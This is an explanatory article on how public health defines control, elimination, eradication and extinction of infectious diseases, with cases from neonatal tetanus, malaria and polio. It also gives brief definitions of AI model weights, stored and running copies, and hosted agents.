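# Control, elimination, eradication and extinction as public-health goals, and what they mean for copies of AI systems

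## What do control, elimination, eradication and extinction mean?

Control, elimination, eradication and extinction are public-health goals for dealing with an infectious disease. They range from keeping cases at an acceptable level to removing the germ from nature and from every laboratory. Governments and health agencies have pursued the more ambitious goals for more than a century. They rid the world of smallpox, but their early campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws failed. The campaigns against polio and guinea-worm disease, already under way in the 1990s, are still going.

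Copies of AI systems raise a comparable question. An AI model is essentially a computer file, which people can copy, move and run in many places at once. Someone who wants to get rid of a model therefore has to decide whether that means fewer copies, no copies in one country or company, or no copies anywhere. Epidemiologists have thought about such distinctions for much longer and have names for them.

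The usual definitions come from the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases, held in Berlin in March 1997. Its two chairs, Dowdle and Hopkins, published the full report as *The eradication of infectious diseases* (1998). Dowdle's short summary, *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (1998), defines each of the five goals in about a sentence and, where possible, gives a model case. Specialists used other definitions before the workshop and have proposed more since, but these five are a good place to start.

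The definitions of these four goals use a few terms from epidemiology. A *pathogen* is the organism or virus that causes an infection. Epidemiologists often call it an "infectious agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents. *Infection* is the presence of the pathogen in a host, and *disease* is the illness it may cause. Infection often occurs without disease. For example, most people who catch poliovirus never feel ill. *Incidence* is the number of new cases in a population over a stated period, such as a year. *Control measures* are anything used to limit the disease, such as vaccination, treatment, clean water or surveillance.

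### The five goals

*Control* means deliberately reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and keeping it there with continued control measures. Dowdle's example is the diarrhoeal diseases. A programme can meet this definition by lowering incidence, prevalence (the number of people who are ill at a given time), the burden of illness, or only the number of deaths. If parents learn to give a dehydrated child a solution of sugar and salts, far fewer children may die of diarrhoea while about as many catch it, and that still counts as control. Local health policymakers choose the acceptable level, so officials in two neighbouring countries with the same number of cases could honestly disagree about whether they have the disease under control.

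*Elimination of disease* means reducing the incidence of a specified disease to zero in a defined area through deliberate effort. The pathogen may still be present, and control measures continue. The standard example is neonatal tetanus, a disease of newborns caused by a bacterium that lives in soil.

*Elimination of infection* is stricter. New infections with a specific pathogen, including unnoticed ones, have to reach zero in the area. Dowdle's examples are measles and polio. A country with no newly paralysed children may still have poliovirus passing unnoticed from person to person. Measures have to continue here too, mainly because of *importation*, the arrival in an area of an infection acquired outside it. If enough people in the area have no immunity, the infection can become established again. Down To Earth's *Africa remains off-track in the fight against vaccine-preventable diseases,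 says WHO report* lists Cabo Verde, Mauritius and Seychelles, which in 2025 became the first countries in sub-Saharan Africa to reach elimination status for measles and rubella. It also mentions that the African Region of the World Health Organization (WHO) was declared free of indigenous wild poliovirus in 2020. The word "indigenous" is needed because the wild virus was still circulating in other parts of the world.

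*Eradication* means that deliberate effort has permanently brought new infections with a pathogen to zero worldwide. Control measures can then stop, as routine vaccination against smallpox did. Smallpox is the only example Dowdle gives.

*Extinction* means that the pathogen no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. Dowdle lists "none" as the example. Smallpox does not qualify, because laboratories still hold the virus.

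Dowdle says these goals differ in four ways: whether they concern the disease or the infection, how far it has to fall, over what area, and whether control measures must continue. Another difference, whether laboratory stocks of the infectious agent may remain, matters only for distinguishing extinction from eradication.

| Goal | Disease or infection? | How far must it fall? | Over what area? | Must control measures continue? | Laboratory stocks |
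|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease | To a locally acceptable level | Local | Yes | May remain |
| Elimination of disease | Disease | Zero new cases | A defined area | Yes | May remain |
| Elimination of infection | Infection | Zero new infections | A defined area | Yes, to stop transmission from returning | May remain |
| Eradication | Infection | Zero new infections, permanently | The world | No | May remain |
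| Extinction | The pathogen itself | No specimen left | Nature and every laboratory | No (by implication) | None |

Dowdle calls the list a hierarchy, and reaching one level usually means reaching the levels below it. A country with no new measles infections will soon have no new measles illness, and if the world has no new infections, neither does any country. But control, elimination and eradication all concern the new cases or infections that arise over a period, while extinction concerns whether the pathogen still exists anywhere. A health service cannot get from eradication to extinction by continuing its earlier work, because vaccination does not destroy the samples stored in laboratories.

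Control, both kinds of elimination, and eradication must all come about "as a result of deliberate efforts", but the definition of extinction has no such clause. A pathogen that died out unaided would therefore be extinct without having been eradicated. Under these definitions, a country where measles died out on its own one year could not claim to have eliminated it.

Eliminating a disease in every country is also not always enough to eradicate it. If every country reached zero new cases but could stay there only by vaccinating for ever, the disease would be eliminated everywhere but not eradicated under Dowdle's definitions, because measures would have to continue. Neonatal tetanus is an example of a disease that could be kept at zero only through continued vaccination.

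### Neonatal tetanus

Tetanus is caused by *Clostridium tetani*, a bacterium that produces a potent toxin and survives as spores in soil and animal faeces. Neonatal tetanus is tetanus in the first 28 days of life. A newborn usually gets it through the umbilical cord, when the cord is cut with an unclean blade or the stump is dressed with an unsterile traditional remedy. The baby seems healthy for several days, then becomes unable to suck, and soon even a touch can set off spasms. *South Sudan eliminates maternal and neonatal tetanus*, written by WHO staff for TechNet-21, puts the death rate among affected newborns at 80 to 100 per cent, especially where few mothers are vaccinated and clean delivery is hard to get.

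Clean hands, clean instruments and proper care of the cord keep the bacterium out of the wound. Vaccinating the mother also protects the baby from birth, because her antibodies cross the placenta. Gavi's *Pakistan is closer than ever to eliminating neonatal tetanus* (2026) cites a WHO estimate that well-timed vaccination of mothers prevents well over 90 per cent of neonatal tetanus deaths. The antibodies act against the toxin and not the bacterium, so the baby of a vaccinated mother can have the infection without developing the disease.

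None of this removes tetanus spores from the soil. The soil is a *reservoir*, which is what epidemiologists call a place outside the human population where a pathogen persists. An animal species can also be a reservoir. *Progress Toward Achieving and Sustaining Maternal and Neonatal Tetanus Elimination* (Jones, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) explains that vaccination has to continue because nobody can clear the spores from the environment and people who survive tetanus gain no immunity from it. Clean delivery has to continue because the spores remain. The Carter Center, an American foundation that works on disease eradication, gives neonatal tetanus as its example of a disease that people could eliminate "while the microbe remains at large".

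Tetanus is also unusual in that it does not pass from person to person, as UNICEF USA's *Maternal and Neonatal Tetanus* notes, so vaccinating one woman does not protect the unvaccinated women around her. Vaccinating someone against measles does help protect others, because an immune person is much less likely to pass it on. Epidemiologists measure transmission with the *reproduction number under control*, written Rc, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes while control measures are in force. Starting from N infections, the expected number after n rounds of transmission is N × Rcⁿ. If Rc is 0.5, 100 infections lead to 50, then 25, and transmission eventually stops. If Rc is 2, they lead to 200, then 400. Stopping measles therefore requires getting Rc below 1 and keeping it there. For tetanus, Rc is already zero and there are no chains of transmission to break,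 but babies still fall ill because every infection comes from the environment.

Under the Dahlem definition, a country has eliminated neonatal tetanus when it has no new cases. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, endorsed elimination as a goal in 1989, but the international programme defines it as fewer than one case per 1,000 live births a year in every district of a country. A district with 20,000 births a year could therefore have 19 cases and still meet the threshold. Because every district must meet it, a country can't offset a high rate in one district with low rates in others.

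The programme restarted in 1999 and expanded to include tetanus in mothers, using neonatal tetanus as the proxy measure for both. Its list of 57 countries grew to 59 after Timor-Leste and South Sudan became independent. According to Jones and colleagues, assessors consider a country for removal from the list once its surveillance data put every district below the threshold. They check whether at least 80 per cent of pregnant women are getting two or more doses of vaccine and whether skilled attendants are present for at least 70 per cent of births. They may also visit health services and run surveys in the worst-performing districts. After validation, WHO recommends a risk analysis every year and a new assessment every five years.

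Vaccination and birth care matter so much here because cases are poorly counted. Jones and colleagues report 1,995 recorded cases worldwide in 2021 and use statistical models to estimate 7,719 deaths. Even if every affected baby died, health services would have reported only about a quarter of the cases. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Maternal and Neonatal Tetanus* puts the reported share below 5 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with those two numbers and may be an older estimate. Either way, a district that reports no cases may have missed them, since most of these deaths happen in remote places.

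South Sudan's validation shows how assessors get round this. They picked Duk county, in Jonglei State, because it had the weakest services among the candidates, with the lowest attendance at antenatal clinics and the fewest births with a skilled attendant. Between 26 November and 3 December 2025, 22 surveyors covered 139 clusters in 76 villages and found that the vaccine protected more than 80 per cent of the women. TechNet-21 reports the conclusion that the county, and therefore the whole country, had eliminated the disease. The reasoning is that if the worst district passes, the better ones will too. This shortcut is sensible, but it depends on having correctly identified the worst district, and the survey measured protection from vaccination without directly observing that tetanus was absent.

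The number of countries that have met the elimination threshold has risen steadily. Jones and colleagues count one in 2000 and 47 by the end of 2022. WHO's *Maternal and Neonatal Tetanus Elimination* gives 49 by December 2024, with ten remaining. UNICEF's *Pakistan closer to eliminating neonatal tetanus after WHO pre-validation for Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) gives eight remaining in June 2026, which means 51 of the 59 had met the threshold by then. UNICEF USA names the eight as Afghanistan, Angola, the Central African Republic, Nigeria, Pakistan, Papua New Guinea, Somalia and Yemen. Sudan and South Sudan were also on WHO's list of ten and have since left it.

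Pakistan is close to meeting the threshold nationwide. About 94 per cent of its people live in areas below it, and Balochistan is the only province still above it. Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the latest province to qualify, passed a preliminary assessment in June 2026. Assessors visited districts with a history of low vaccination and reviewed three years of surveillance data. They could not enter South Waziristan, so they relied on an audit of the vaccination campaign there. In May, weeks before the announcement, a surveillance officer in the province's Mansehra district took a call from a hospital about a newborn who could no longer suck. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, describes the case in its account of the province's success. The case doesn't contradict that success, because a single case is well within the threshold.

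Countries still report cases after validation. India was validated in 2015 and reported 65 cases in 2022, down from 3,287 in 2000. In September 2026 WHO gave India an award for sustaining elimination for a decade, according to The New Indian Express' *WHO honours India for sustaining maternal, neonatal tetanus elimination for a decade*. Chad was validated in 2019 and reported 269 cases in 2022, nearly twice its figure for 2000, though better reporting may account for some of the rise. Jones and colleagues found that reported cases had risen since 2020 in 18 of the 59 countries, 13 of which had already been validated. They say the COVID-19 pandemic slowed the programme by disrupting routine vaccination.

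The work of preventing a disease looks much the same before and after elimination. *Opening a door to knowledge and safety for Mothers* (Napoli, Raut and colleagues, 2026) describes a visit to a health centre in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, around the time the country was celebrating elimination. The head nurse and his team were vaccinating an average of 260 women a month against tetanus. One 21-year-old, four months into her second pregnancy, was getting her first dose. Her child's protection depended on her visit, regardless of the country's official status.

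### What makes a disease eradicable

The Dahlem participants held that any infectious disease could in theory be eradicated with the right tools, and they settled on three main indicators of whether eradication is realistic. First, there must be an effective intervention that interrupts transmission in the field as well as in trials. Second, there must be a practical diagnostic tool, sensitive and specific enough to detect infections that could be passed on and simple enough for laboratories with few resources. Third, the pathogen must need humans for its life cycle, with no other vertebrate reservoir and no ability to multiply in the environment. Dowdle adds that a reservoir is not an absolute barrier if people can reach it with effective tools. Tetanus has an excellent vaccine but is still not a realistic candidate, because its reservoir is the soil. In 1993 an international task force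 reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six eradicable.

Eliminating a disease in one country proves that a tool can work, but it is weaker evidence that the tool will work elsewhere. Good sanitation and a strong health system may have contributed much to the success, and another country may have neither. A judgment that a disease is not eradicable is also provisional. Dowdle expected some of these judgments to change as researchers found new tools, or as obstacles that looked serious on paper proved manageable.

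A disease that meets all three indicators is only a candidate for eradication. Eradication costs more than control in the short term, and may well take money and staff from work on diseases that kill more people. If it succeeds, no one falls ill or dies of the disease again, and control programmes can close. The workshop found no settled way to weigh the costs against the benefits, because economists disagree about how to value benefits that continue indefinitely and whether to discount them at all. It considered cost-effectiveness analysis the most useful method available, with the results stated in terms of health.

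Eradication is an all-or-nothing goal, which brings its own risks. A control programme that gets three-quarters of the way has prevented a great deal of illness, and its managers can carry on next year. An eradication programme that gets almost all the way has done so too, but it has not achieved what its donors were promised, and it cannot shut down. War in a single region, or one government that declines to follow the strategy, can keep it from finishing. Dowdle concludes, "There is no room for failure." He also describes the advantages of eradication campaigns, including a clear objective and a limited duration, whereas control has no end date. In his account, the campaigns appeal to funders because they set high standards for surveillance and logistics, train capable staff and help to build up health services.

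Dowdle notes that the definitions of control and elimination also apply to noninfectious diseases, but he does not develop the point. Scurvy, for example, is caused by a lack of vitamin C. A country can reduce it to a tolerable level, or to zero, and it will stay there as long as people eat properly. *Elimination of disease* therefore applies to scurvy, but *elimination of infection*, *eradication* and *extinction* do not, because their definitions refer to a specific pathogen and scurvy has none. Neonatal tetanus is closer to scurvy than to measles because, although it has a pathogen, it does not spread from person to person, and health workers must protect each new generation to prevent it.

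### Model weights, copies and agents

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*. Developers train the model by having a computer adjust these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable software and hardware can run the model. The file can be on several disks at once, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

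A *stored copy* is a saved file of a model's weights, for example on a company's server or in a backup. A *running copy* is a model whose weights a machine has loaded into memory and is using to turn inputs into outputs. One stored copy is enough to start any number of running copies. Stopping a running copy leaves the stored file in place. A running copy may also continue after the file is deleted, because the machine may already have everything it needs in memory.

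An *AI agent* is a running model connected to instructions and to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. The result of each step goes back into the model as input for the next. In a *hosted agent*, the model runs on servers operated by its developer or another provider, while the software that connects it to the tools may run elsewhere and communicate with those servers over a network. That software does not contain the model's weights, so someone who copies it gets the instructions and the links to the tools, but not the model.

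## Why do experts still disagree about the words?

The Dahlem participants were trying to settle an argument more than 35 years old. In the early 1960s, while governments were paying for a worldwide campaign to "eradicate" malaria, specialists used that word for anything from making a disease tolerable to destroying the last germ. Cohen, Moonen and colleagues (2010), in *How absolute is zero?*, collected many of the competing definitions when 39 countries were considering whether to eliminate malaria. They thought the definitions had practical consequences, because a health ministry cannot estimate a campaign's cost until it knows what would count as finishing.

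### Eradication in the early 1960s

T. A. Cockburn gave the strictest definition in *Eradication of Infectious Diseases* (1961), where he argued that a disease is not eradicated while any member of the pathogen species survives. The Dahlem participants would call the loss of every member extinction. By Cockburn's standard, smallpox is still not eradicated, because laboratories keep the virus. He also had doubts about eradicating a disease from one region, because travellers or insects could bring the infection back at any time. If health workers had to keep up control measures to prevent that, he thought they were running a control programme.

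Soper, who had spent years getting rid of mosquitoes in Brazil, took the opposing view. In *Problems to Be Solved if the Eradication of Tuberculosis Is to Be Realized* (1962), he defined eradication as removing any possibility that the disease will occur, even when nobody takes preventive measures. He added that the definition also works for a town, a state or a country with the words "unless reintroduction occurs" attached. On this view, a country that had got rid of smallpox could say it had eradicated the disease, and the statement would still be true if a sick traveller arrived the next year.

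Soper did not expect local success to last by itself, though. His *Rehabilitation of the Eradication Concept in Prevention of Communicable Diseases* (1965) describes how inspectors had cleared *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever in towns, from many of the coastal cities of north-east Brazil by 1933. The mosquitoes came back from the suburbs, and clearing the suburbs turned out to be cheaper than guarding the cities for ever. Then they came back from the interior, and by 1946 from neighbouring countries. In 1947 Brazil proposed a programme for the whole of the Americas, which the Pan American Health Organization approved. Soper concluded that a purely national success needs "eternal vigilance", and that a campaign has to keep expanding until it has cleared every place from which the infection could return. He and Cockburn therefore agreed about the danger of reinfection,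 but disagreed about whether a country that had cleared its own territory and still faced that danger could call the result eradication.

Andrews and Langmuir (1963), in *The Philosophy of Disease Eradication*, required less than either of them, only the continued absence of transmission within a specified area. Their definition doesn't specify whether the pathogen survives elsewhere or whether control measures can stop. Cohen and colleagues also found a looser definition, under which a disease is eradicated once it "ceases to constitute an important public health problem", which most specialists would now call control.

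In October 1962, a new committee of the American Public Health Association tried to end the confusion. Its members agreed unanimously that no disease is eradicated until its pathogen is gone from the entire world, according to *Can Tuberculosis Be Eradicated?* (Perkins, 1963). The association's journal had printed Soper's definition five months earlier.

### How a global campaign left out most of Africa

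The World Health Assembly adopted the goal of worldwide malaria eradication in 1955. The resulting Global Malaria Eradication Program relied heavily on spraying insecticide inside homes. It never included most of Africa, where malaria was worst. In 1956 WHO's expert committee on malaria wrote that the long transmission season, the extreme intensity of infection and weak infrastructure would probably block any large eradication programme there. By 1964 the campaign covered about 3.2 per cent of the Africans at risk, mostly at the edges of malaria's range.

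This looks like a contradiction today, and Cohen and colleagues partly explain it by the vocabulary of the time. "Eradication" had no fixed geographical scope, so a campaign could aim to eradicate malaria in one country after another without first promising to clear it from the whole world. The omission still conflicted with the programme's global mission and with the advice of a 1950 conference in Kampala. The conference had urged African governments to control malaria by modern methods as soon as they could, however intense it was, without waiting for more experiments.

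Soper saw no insurmountable obstacle to getting rid of malaria in Africa. He acknowledged that the continent had unusually efficient mosquitoes, poor transport, too few trained staff and little money. But its main malaria mosquitoes live close to people, and he expected this habit to lead to their defeat because it makes them easier to find and kill, even though it also makes them good at spreading the disease.

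WHO retreated from the goal in stages. In 1961 it accepted that some countries would need a long "pre-eradication" period. Its experts later conceded that a pre-eradication programme with no prospect of moving on was really a control programme. In 1969 WHO officially changed the goal to control. *Recommendations of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* (1993), published by the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that the campaign cost an estimated 1.4 billion dollars between 1955 and 1965. It lists insecticide-resistant mosquitoes, drug-resistant parasites, poor administration and rising costs among the causes of the campaign's failure.

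Henderson, who directed the successful smallpox campaign, calls the malaria campaign a "costly failure" in *Eradication*. He is plainly right under the Dahlem definition, since malaria still infects people in much of the world, but the record is mixed under Soper's. Twenty-four countries eradicated malaria during the campaign and were still free of it in 2010. Most were islands or bordered another country that had succeeded.

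Cohen and colleagues therefore attribute the campaign's reputation as a failure partly to a definition that specialists settled on later. But the programme also abandoned its worldwide aim, so it fell short of what its founders wanted. By Soper's rule about clearing every source of reinfection, leaving out most of Africa was a serious gap in the plan. The definition mainly changes how to describe the 24 countries. Soper would say they eradicated malaria, while someone using the Dahlem terms would say they eliminated it.

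### Where "elimination" came from

"Elimination" seems to have entered the debate as a slightly more cautious word for "eradication." In 1959 the delegates at an American conference on tuberculosis agreed on "eradication" as their objective, then changed it to "elimination" in the closing session. Perkins, who ran the National Tuberculosis Association, said at the time that he thought the two words were synonyms.

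Anthony Payne, an epidemiologist at Yale, distinguished "elimination" from "eradication" in a 1962 address, published the following year. In the Latin he started from, to eradicate something is to pull it up by the root (*radix*), and to eliminate it is to put it over the threshold (*limen*). In Perkins's retelling, someone who puts the cat out has eliminated it from the house, but the cat is alive and may come back in. Perkins did not find the distinction very useful, because anyone who says "eliminated" has to say from where, and might as well say "eradicated from the United States".

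Payne's threshold could be the border of an area, so that eliminating a disease means having none of it inside the border, or it could be a level of disease, so that eliminating it means having very little. Cohen and colleagues quote him as allowing the pathogen to persist if it rarely or never makes people ill. Both meanings of "elimination" are still in use, and much of the present confusion comes from people hearing one when the speaker intends the other.

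Hinman proposed a more careful scheme in 1962, with four stages: control, elimination, regional eradication and eradication. In his scheme, a country has eliminated a disease when it no longer occurs there continuously but the threat from outside is great enough that control measures must continue. The country reaches regional eradication when it can stop those measures and rely on surveillance and a quick response to imported cases. The Dahlem list has no separate name for regional eradication, although a country would budget quite differently for it than for elimination.

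According to Cohen and colleagues, an international conference in 1982 produced the first official definition of elimination as distinct from eradication. It used the geographical meaning, in which transmission disappears from an area but importation can bring it back. Writers still disagreed about whether a region could then reduce its control measures. In 1984 Chin, writing about polio, thought a region that had stopped transmission could relax or drop some of them, depending on how often the infection arrived and how easily health workers could contain it. The Dahlem definition rules this out because it includes continued measures in elimination itself.

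Frank Fenner, a virologist who co-wrote the history of smallpox eradication, made the best-known argument against local eradication. Measles often dies out in a household or city district without intervention and then returns, so he thought talk of eradicating it there meant little. In 1988 he wrote that most epidemiologists reserved the word for areas large and isolated enough to make reinfection unlikely. He later called "regional eradication" an oxymoron, because in most cases the pathogen can come back, so control measures have to continue.

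The argument works better for measles than for malaria. Measles can spread almost anywhere that enough people lack immunity, but malaria also needs the right mosquitoes and climate. Imported cases still sometimes set off small outbreaks in the 24 countries, but malaria has not re-established itself there. People who work on different diseases can therefore reach different conclusions about local eradication without being mistaken.

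By 1993 "elimination" had gained more meanings. In recommendations that CDC published, the International Task Force for Disease Eradication used the word for the absence of a disease from one country or continent, and for the absence of human illness while the microbe survives, as with neonatal tetanus. The task force also used it for preventing one consequence of a disease, such as blindness from the parasitic worm disease onchocerciasis, and for stopping the transmission of yaws while former patients still have late, non-infectious damage. It noted that WHO aimed to "eliminate" leprosy by reducing it to below one case per 10,000 people.

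### Two attempts to revise the Dahlem definitions

The Dahlem definitions were no more than a year old when Dowdle presented them at a 1998 conference in Atlanta on eliminating and eradicating diseases, and many attendees were unhappy with them. One work group, whose conclusions CDC published, regarded elimination as a kind of control and advised people to avoid the word "elimination" as far as possible.

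CDC's *Comments and Discussion Following Workgroup Reports* records the objections without naming the speakers. One speaker said that dictionaries treat "elimination" and "eradication" as synonyms, and had heard that some languages cannot distinguish them. A Spanish- or French-speaking minister who is told that a disease has been eliminated but not eradicated may wonder what the difference is. Another speaker worked with people who have spina bifida, a birth defect of the spine. Some of them were offended by talk of "eliminating" it, because it sounded like a plan to kill them or their children. That speaker preferred phrases such as "complete prevention" or "80% control".

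At least one participant wanted to keep the word. Bringing down a very common infection, stopping the last chains of transmission and running a global campaign require different strategies, and the speaker argued that the categories should therefore differ too. The participants reached no consensus, and one from WHO suggested giving the question to a small group.

Eight people met in Atlanta on 1 and 2 June 1998. CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report* contains their proposal to consider dropping "elimination" and to speak instead of degrees of control that lead, where possible, to eradication. They proposed defining eradication as the absence of the pathogen from nature in a defined area because of deliberate efforts. Control measures could stop once there was no longer any risk of importation. This definition brought back regional eradication, which the Dahlem participants had called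 a contradiction the year before. Dowdle was one of the eight, so he helped write the proposed replacement for the definitions he had just presented.

The Atlanta proposal is attractive because a programme would need only one word for success and could add the name of the place. But a government can stop vaccinating once a disease is eradicated in the Dahlem sense, whereas a region could eradicate polio in the Atlanta sense and still need to vaccinate every child. An official would therefore need more information before stopping vaccination. The group expected the debate to continue and remarked that common usage decides what words mean. Its proposal did not become common usage, and WHO went on using "elimination".

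The question came up again at the Ernst Strüngmann Forum's *Disease Eradication in the Context of Global Health in the 21st Century*, a week-long meeting in Frankfurt that began in late August 2010. Stephen Cochi, another member of the Atlanta group, chaired it. The organisers asked two of its four working groups whether experience since the 1990s meant the terms needed refining. Cochi and Dowdle describe the outcome in "The Eradication of Infectious Diseases", the first chapter of the forum's volume. *Global eradication* would mean the absence of the pathogen from nature worldwide, and *regional eradication* its absence from a defined area. *Elimination* would have a narrower meaning than before, applying to a disease that people can keep at zero in an area only by continuing their efforts indefinitely. The new wording on when measures may stop also reflected worries about security.

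### Polio in the Americas under each definition

Polio in the Americas shows how much the choice of definition matters. In 1985 the Pan American Health Organization set out to eliminate the disease from the region by 1990. The last cases occurred in Peru in 1991, and an international commission declared the region free of polio in 1994. By then wild poliovirus was no longer spreading in the Americas, but it was still spreading in Asia and Africa, laboratories held samples of it, and health workers in the Americas were still vaccinating children. Several of the definitions are older than these events, so the table applies their wording to the situation in 1994.

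| Definition | Polio in the Americas in 1994 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cockburn, 1961 | Controlled | The virus survived, and vaccination continued |
| Soper, 1962 | Eradicated | It could occur again only if someone reintroduced it |
| American Public Health Association committee, 1962 | Not eradicated | The virus remained elsewhere in the world |
| Hinman, 1962 | Eliminated | The threat from outside still required vaccination |
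| Andrews and Langmuir, 1963 | Eradicated | Transmission had stopped in a specified area |
| Payne, 1963 | Eliminated | The virus was outside the region's borders |
| Perkins, 1963 | Eradicated or eliminated | He treated the two words as synonyms |
| Conference of 1982, and Chin, 1984 | Eliminated | Transmission had stopped, but importation could restart it |
| Fenner | Eliminated | The virus could return, so measures had to continue |
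| Task force, 1993 | Eliminated | The disease was absent from one region only |
| Dahlem Workshop, 1997 | Infection eliminated | New infections were at zero in the region, and vaccination continued |
| Atlanta work group, 1998 | Controlled | It counted elimination as a kind of control |
| Atlanta small group, 1998 | Eradicated from the region | The virus was absent from nature there |
| Frankfurt forum, 2010 | Regionally eradicated | The virus was absent from nature there |

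The loosest definition from the 1960s would have allowed "eradicated" even earlier, when cases became too few to be an important problem. All these writers could agree on what happened in Peru and where the virus was in 1994. The danger is in how other people act on the word. A finance minister who reads "eradicated" and knows the word only from smallpox might cut the vaccination budget, which in 1994 would have left children exposed to a virus still circulating on other continents.

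### Elimination as a public health problem

Payne's other threshold, a low level of disease, survives in the phrase "elimination as a public health problem". Eliminating a disease in this sense means bringing it below a target set by WHO and keeping it there. In 1997 the World Health Assembly called for the elimination of lymphatic filariasis, the worm infection that causes elephantiasis, "as a public health problem". In the same year, as Dowdle notes, WHO named leprosy, onchocerciasis and Chagas disease as candidates for this kind of elimination within ten years. A speaker in Atlanta thanked the Dahlem participants for having "eradicated" the phrase, but it stayed in use long afterwards.

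Khawar, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, reviewed 55 strategy documents from WHO and other leading health organisations, found in a search that ended in August 2022. They identified nine different goals for 27 infectious conditions, 11 of which had more than one goal, and compared the goals with the Dahlem definitions. One goal, permanent reduction to zero worldwide, matched eradication. Two matched elimination: interruption of transmission, and interruption of endemic transmission (the kind that continues locally without new arrivals). The other six amounted to control, though four of them had "elimination" in their names. One of those four, "elimination as a public health problem", applied to 13 conditions.

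The targets vary widely. For leprosy, the target is fewer than one patient per 10,000 people, so a country of 100 million could have 9,999 patients and still count as having eliminated the disease. For trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, the targets are fewer than 5 per cent of children with active disease and fewer than 0.2 per cent of people aged 15 and over with the late stage, in which the eyelashes turn inwards. Tuberculosis has three successive targets. A country with many cases aims to "end the epidemic", which means fewer than 10 new cases per 100,000 people a year. A country with few cases aims for "pre-elimination" at fewer than 10 per million, and then for elimination as a public health problem at fewer than one per million.

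What officials count also matters. The task force of 1993 described the leprosy target as one of incidence, whereas Khawar and colleagues list it as prevalence. Prevalence depends partly on how long people remain patients, so a health service that cures them faster can lower prevalence even if just as many people catch leprosy every year. Faster cures are good for patients, but the lower prevalence does not show that transmission has fallen.

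Neonatal tetanus is Dowdle's model case of elimination of disease, but the international programme accepts a low rate of cases, so Khawar and colleagues list it under elimination as a public health problem, which they regard as control. By that classification, the countries that have passed WHO's assessment have only controlled the disease. The classification is imprecise too. The target for eliminating rabies as a public health problem is zero human deaths. Since rabies almost always kills once symptoms appear, a country that meets this target has come very close to eliminating the human disease in the Dahlem sense.

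The phrase has political appeal. Khawar and colleagues say its purpose was to secure the political momentum that any joint health campaign needs. A target with a number and a date gives a government something to reach and announce, even for diseases that nobody yet knows how to bring to zero. As early as 1962, Perkins called the phrase a convenient way to make an unrealistic-sounding objective palatable, and he accepted that a numerical target could be a useful step towards eradication.

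He also thought the phrase contradicted itself, because a disease that is still present has not been eliminated, and that "suppression" or "control" would be more accurate. He further objected that no natural level exists at which a disease stops being a public health problem. A boy with smallpox had recently passed through New York on his way from Brazil to Canada, and that one patient was enough to make smallpox a problem for the American authorities again. In Perkins's day people also took the phrase to mean that special control measures could end. The newer WHO documents require continued action after a country reaches the target, so someone who remembers the old meaning could hear the announcement and wrongly conclude that the measures can stop.

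Khawar and colleagues worry most that funding will fall, because a government that believes it has finished with a disease may spend the money on something else, and donors may leave. They cite evidence that some countries that met the leprosy target now detect only about half of their cases. They also blame the return of tuberculosis in rich countries in the 1990s on confident predictions that had led governments to cut spending. Neither example proves that the word alone caused the harm, because a government might cut spending on a rare disease whatever word people used. But both show why announcing success can be risky while people are still catching the disease.

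National governments have added their own variations. England set a goal of ending, or even eradicating, HIV transmission by 2030 and defined this goal as fewer than 100 new cases a year. Australia used "virtual elimination" to mean a 90 per cent reduction in new infections between 2010 and 2025. WHO used the term only for mother-to-child transmission, and allowed a rate of up to 2 per cent, or 5 per cent in countries where mothers breastfeed.

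Khawar and colleagues ask that "eradication" be reserved for the whole world, and suggest rephrasing "elimination as a public health problem" as an advanced level of control. The new wording would be more accurate, but it would lose some of the appeal that made programmes adopt the old phrase. A speaker in Atlanta had hoped health workers could make control itself sound "exciting and saleable".

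## Does elimination mean no cases at all?

In its strict sense, elimination means zero new infections in a defined area, but this is hard to take literally while the pathogen circulates elsewhere. Suppose a woman catches malaria abroad and brings it home to a country that has none. Her infection is imported, so it does not count against elimination. But if a mosquito there bites her and later infects her neighbour, the country has a new local infection.

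Malaria specialists named these types of case during the worldwide campaign of the 1950s and 1960s. The woman's case is *imported*. The neighbour's is *introduced*, because it comes directly from an imported case, and any later case in the chain is *indigenous*. The campaign's planners wanted no indigenous cases but accepted that some introduced ones would occur. WHO has since been less consistent, as Cohen and colleagues show. In a 2007 manual, WHO wrote that a country could apply for malaria-free certification after three years with no locally acquired cases, including introduced ones. Under its certification rule from the same year, only clusters of three or more linked local cases disqualified a country.

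Yekutiel, who later wrote a critical study of eradication campaigns, complained in 1960 that a few malaria programmes had taken "zero" literally and kept spraying longer than they needed to. He thought cases only had to be few enough that they could not restart transmission, or that health workers could find and treat them in time.

### The arithmetic of importation

Cohen and colleagues examined the idea of zero local cases with a *branching process*, a model in which each case leads to a random number of further cases. The average of that number is Rc, the reproduction number under control. One imported case therefore leads to Rc introduced cases on average. Each of those leads to Rc more, which makes Rc² in the second generation, Rc³ in the third, and so on. If S is the total number of local cases per import, then

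S = Rc + Rc² + Rc³ + …

Multiplying both sides by Rc gives the same series without its first term:

Rc × S = Rc² + Rc³ + Rc⁴ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − Rc × S = Rc, and therefore

S = Rc / (1 − Rc)

The formula holds only when Rc is below 1. Otherwise the series has no finite sum, and malaria tends to become endemic again. The same reasoning applies to anything that copies itself, including software.

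| Rc | Local cases per import | Local cases from 1,000 imports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 250 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 333 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9,000 |

At an Rc of 0.2, 200 of the 250 local cases are introduced and 50 are indigenous. A country with that much importation would miss even the older target of no indigenous cases, although malaria there would soon die out if infected travellers stopped arriving. The table also shows that local cases rise faster as Rc approaches 1. If Rc rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the country would have nine times as many local cases from the same number of imported ones.

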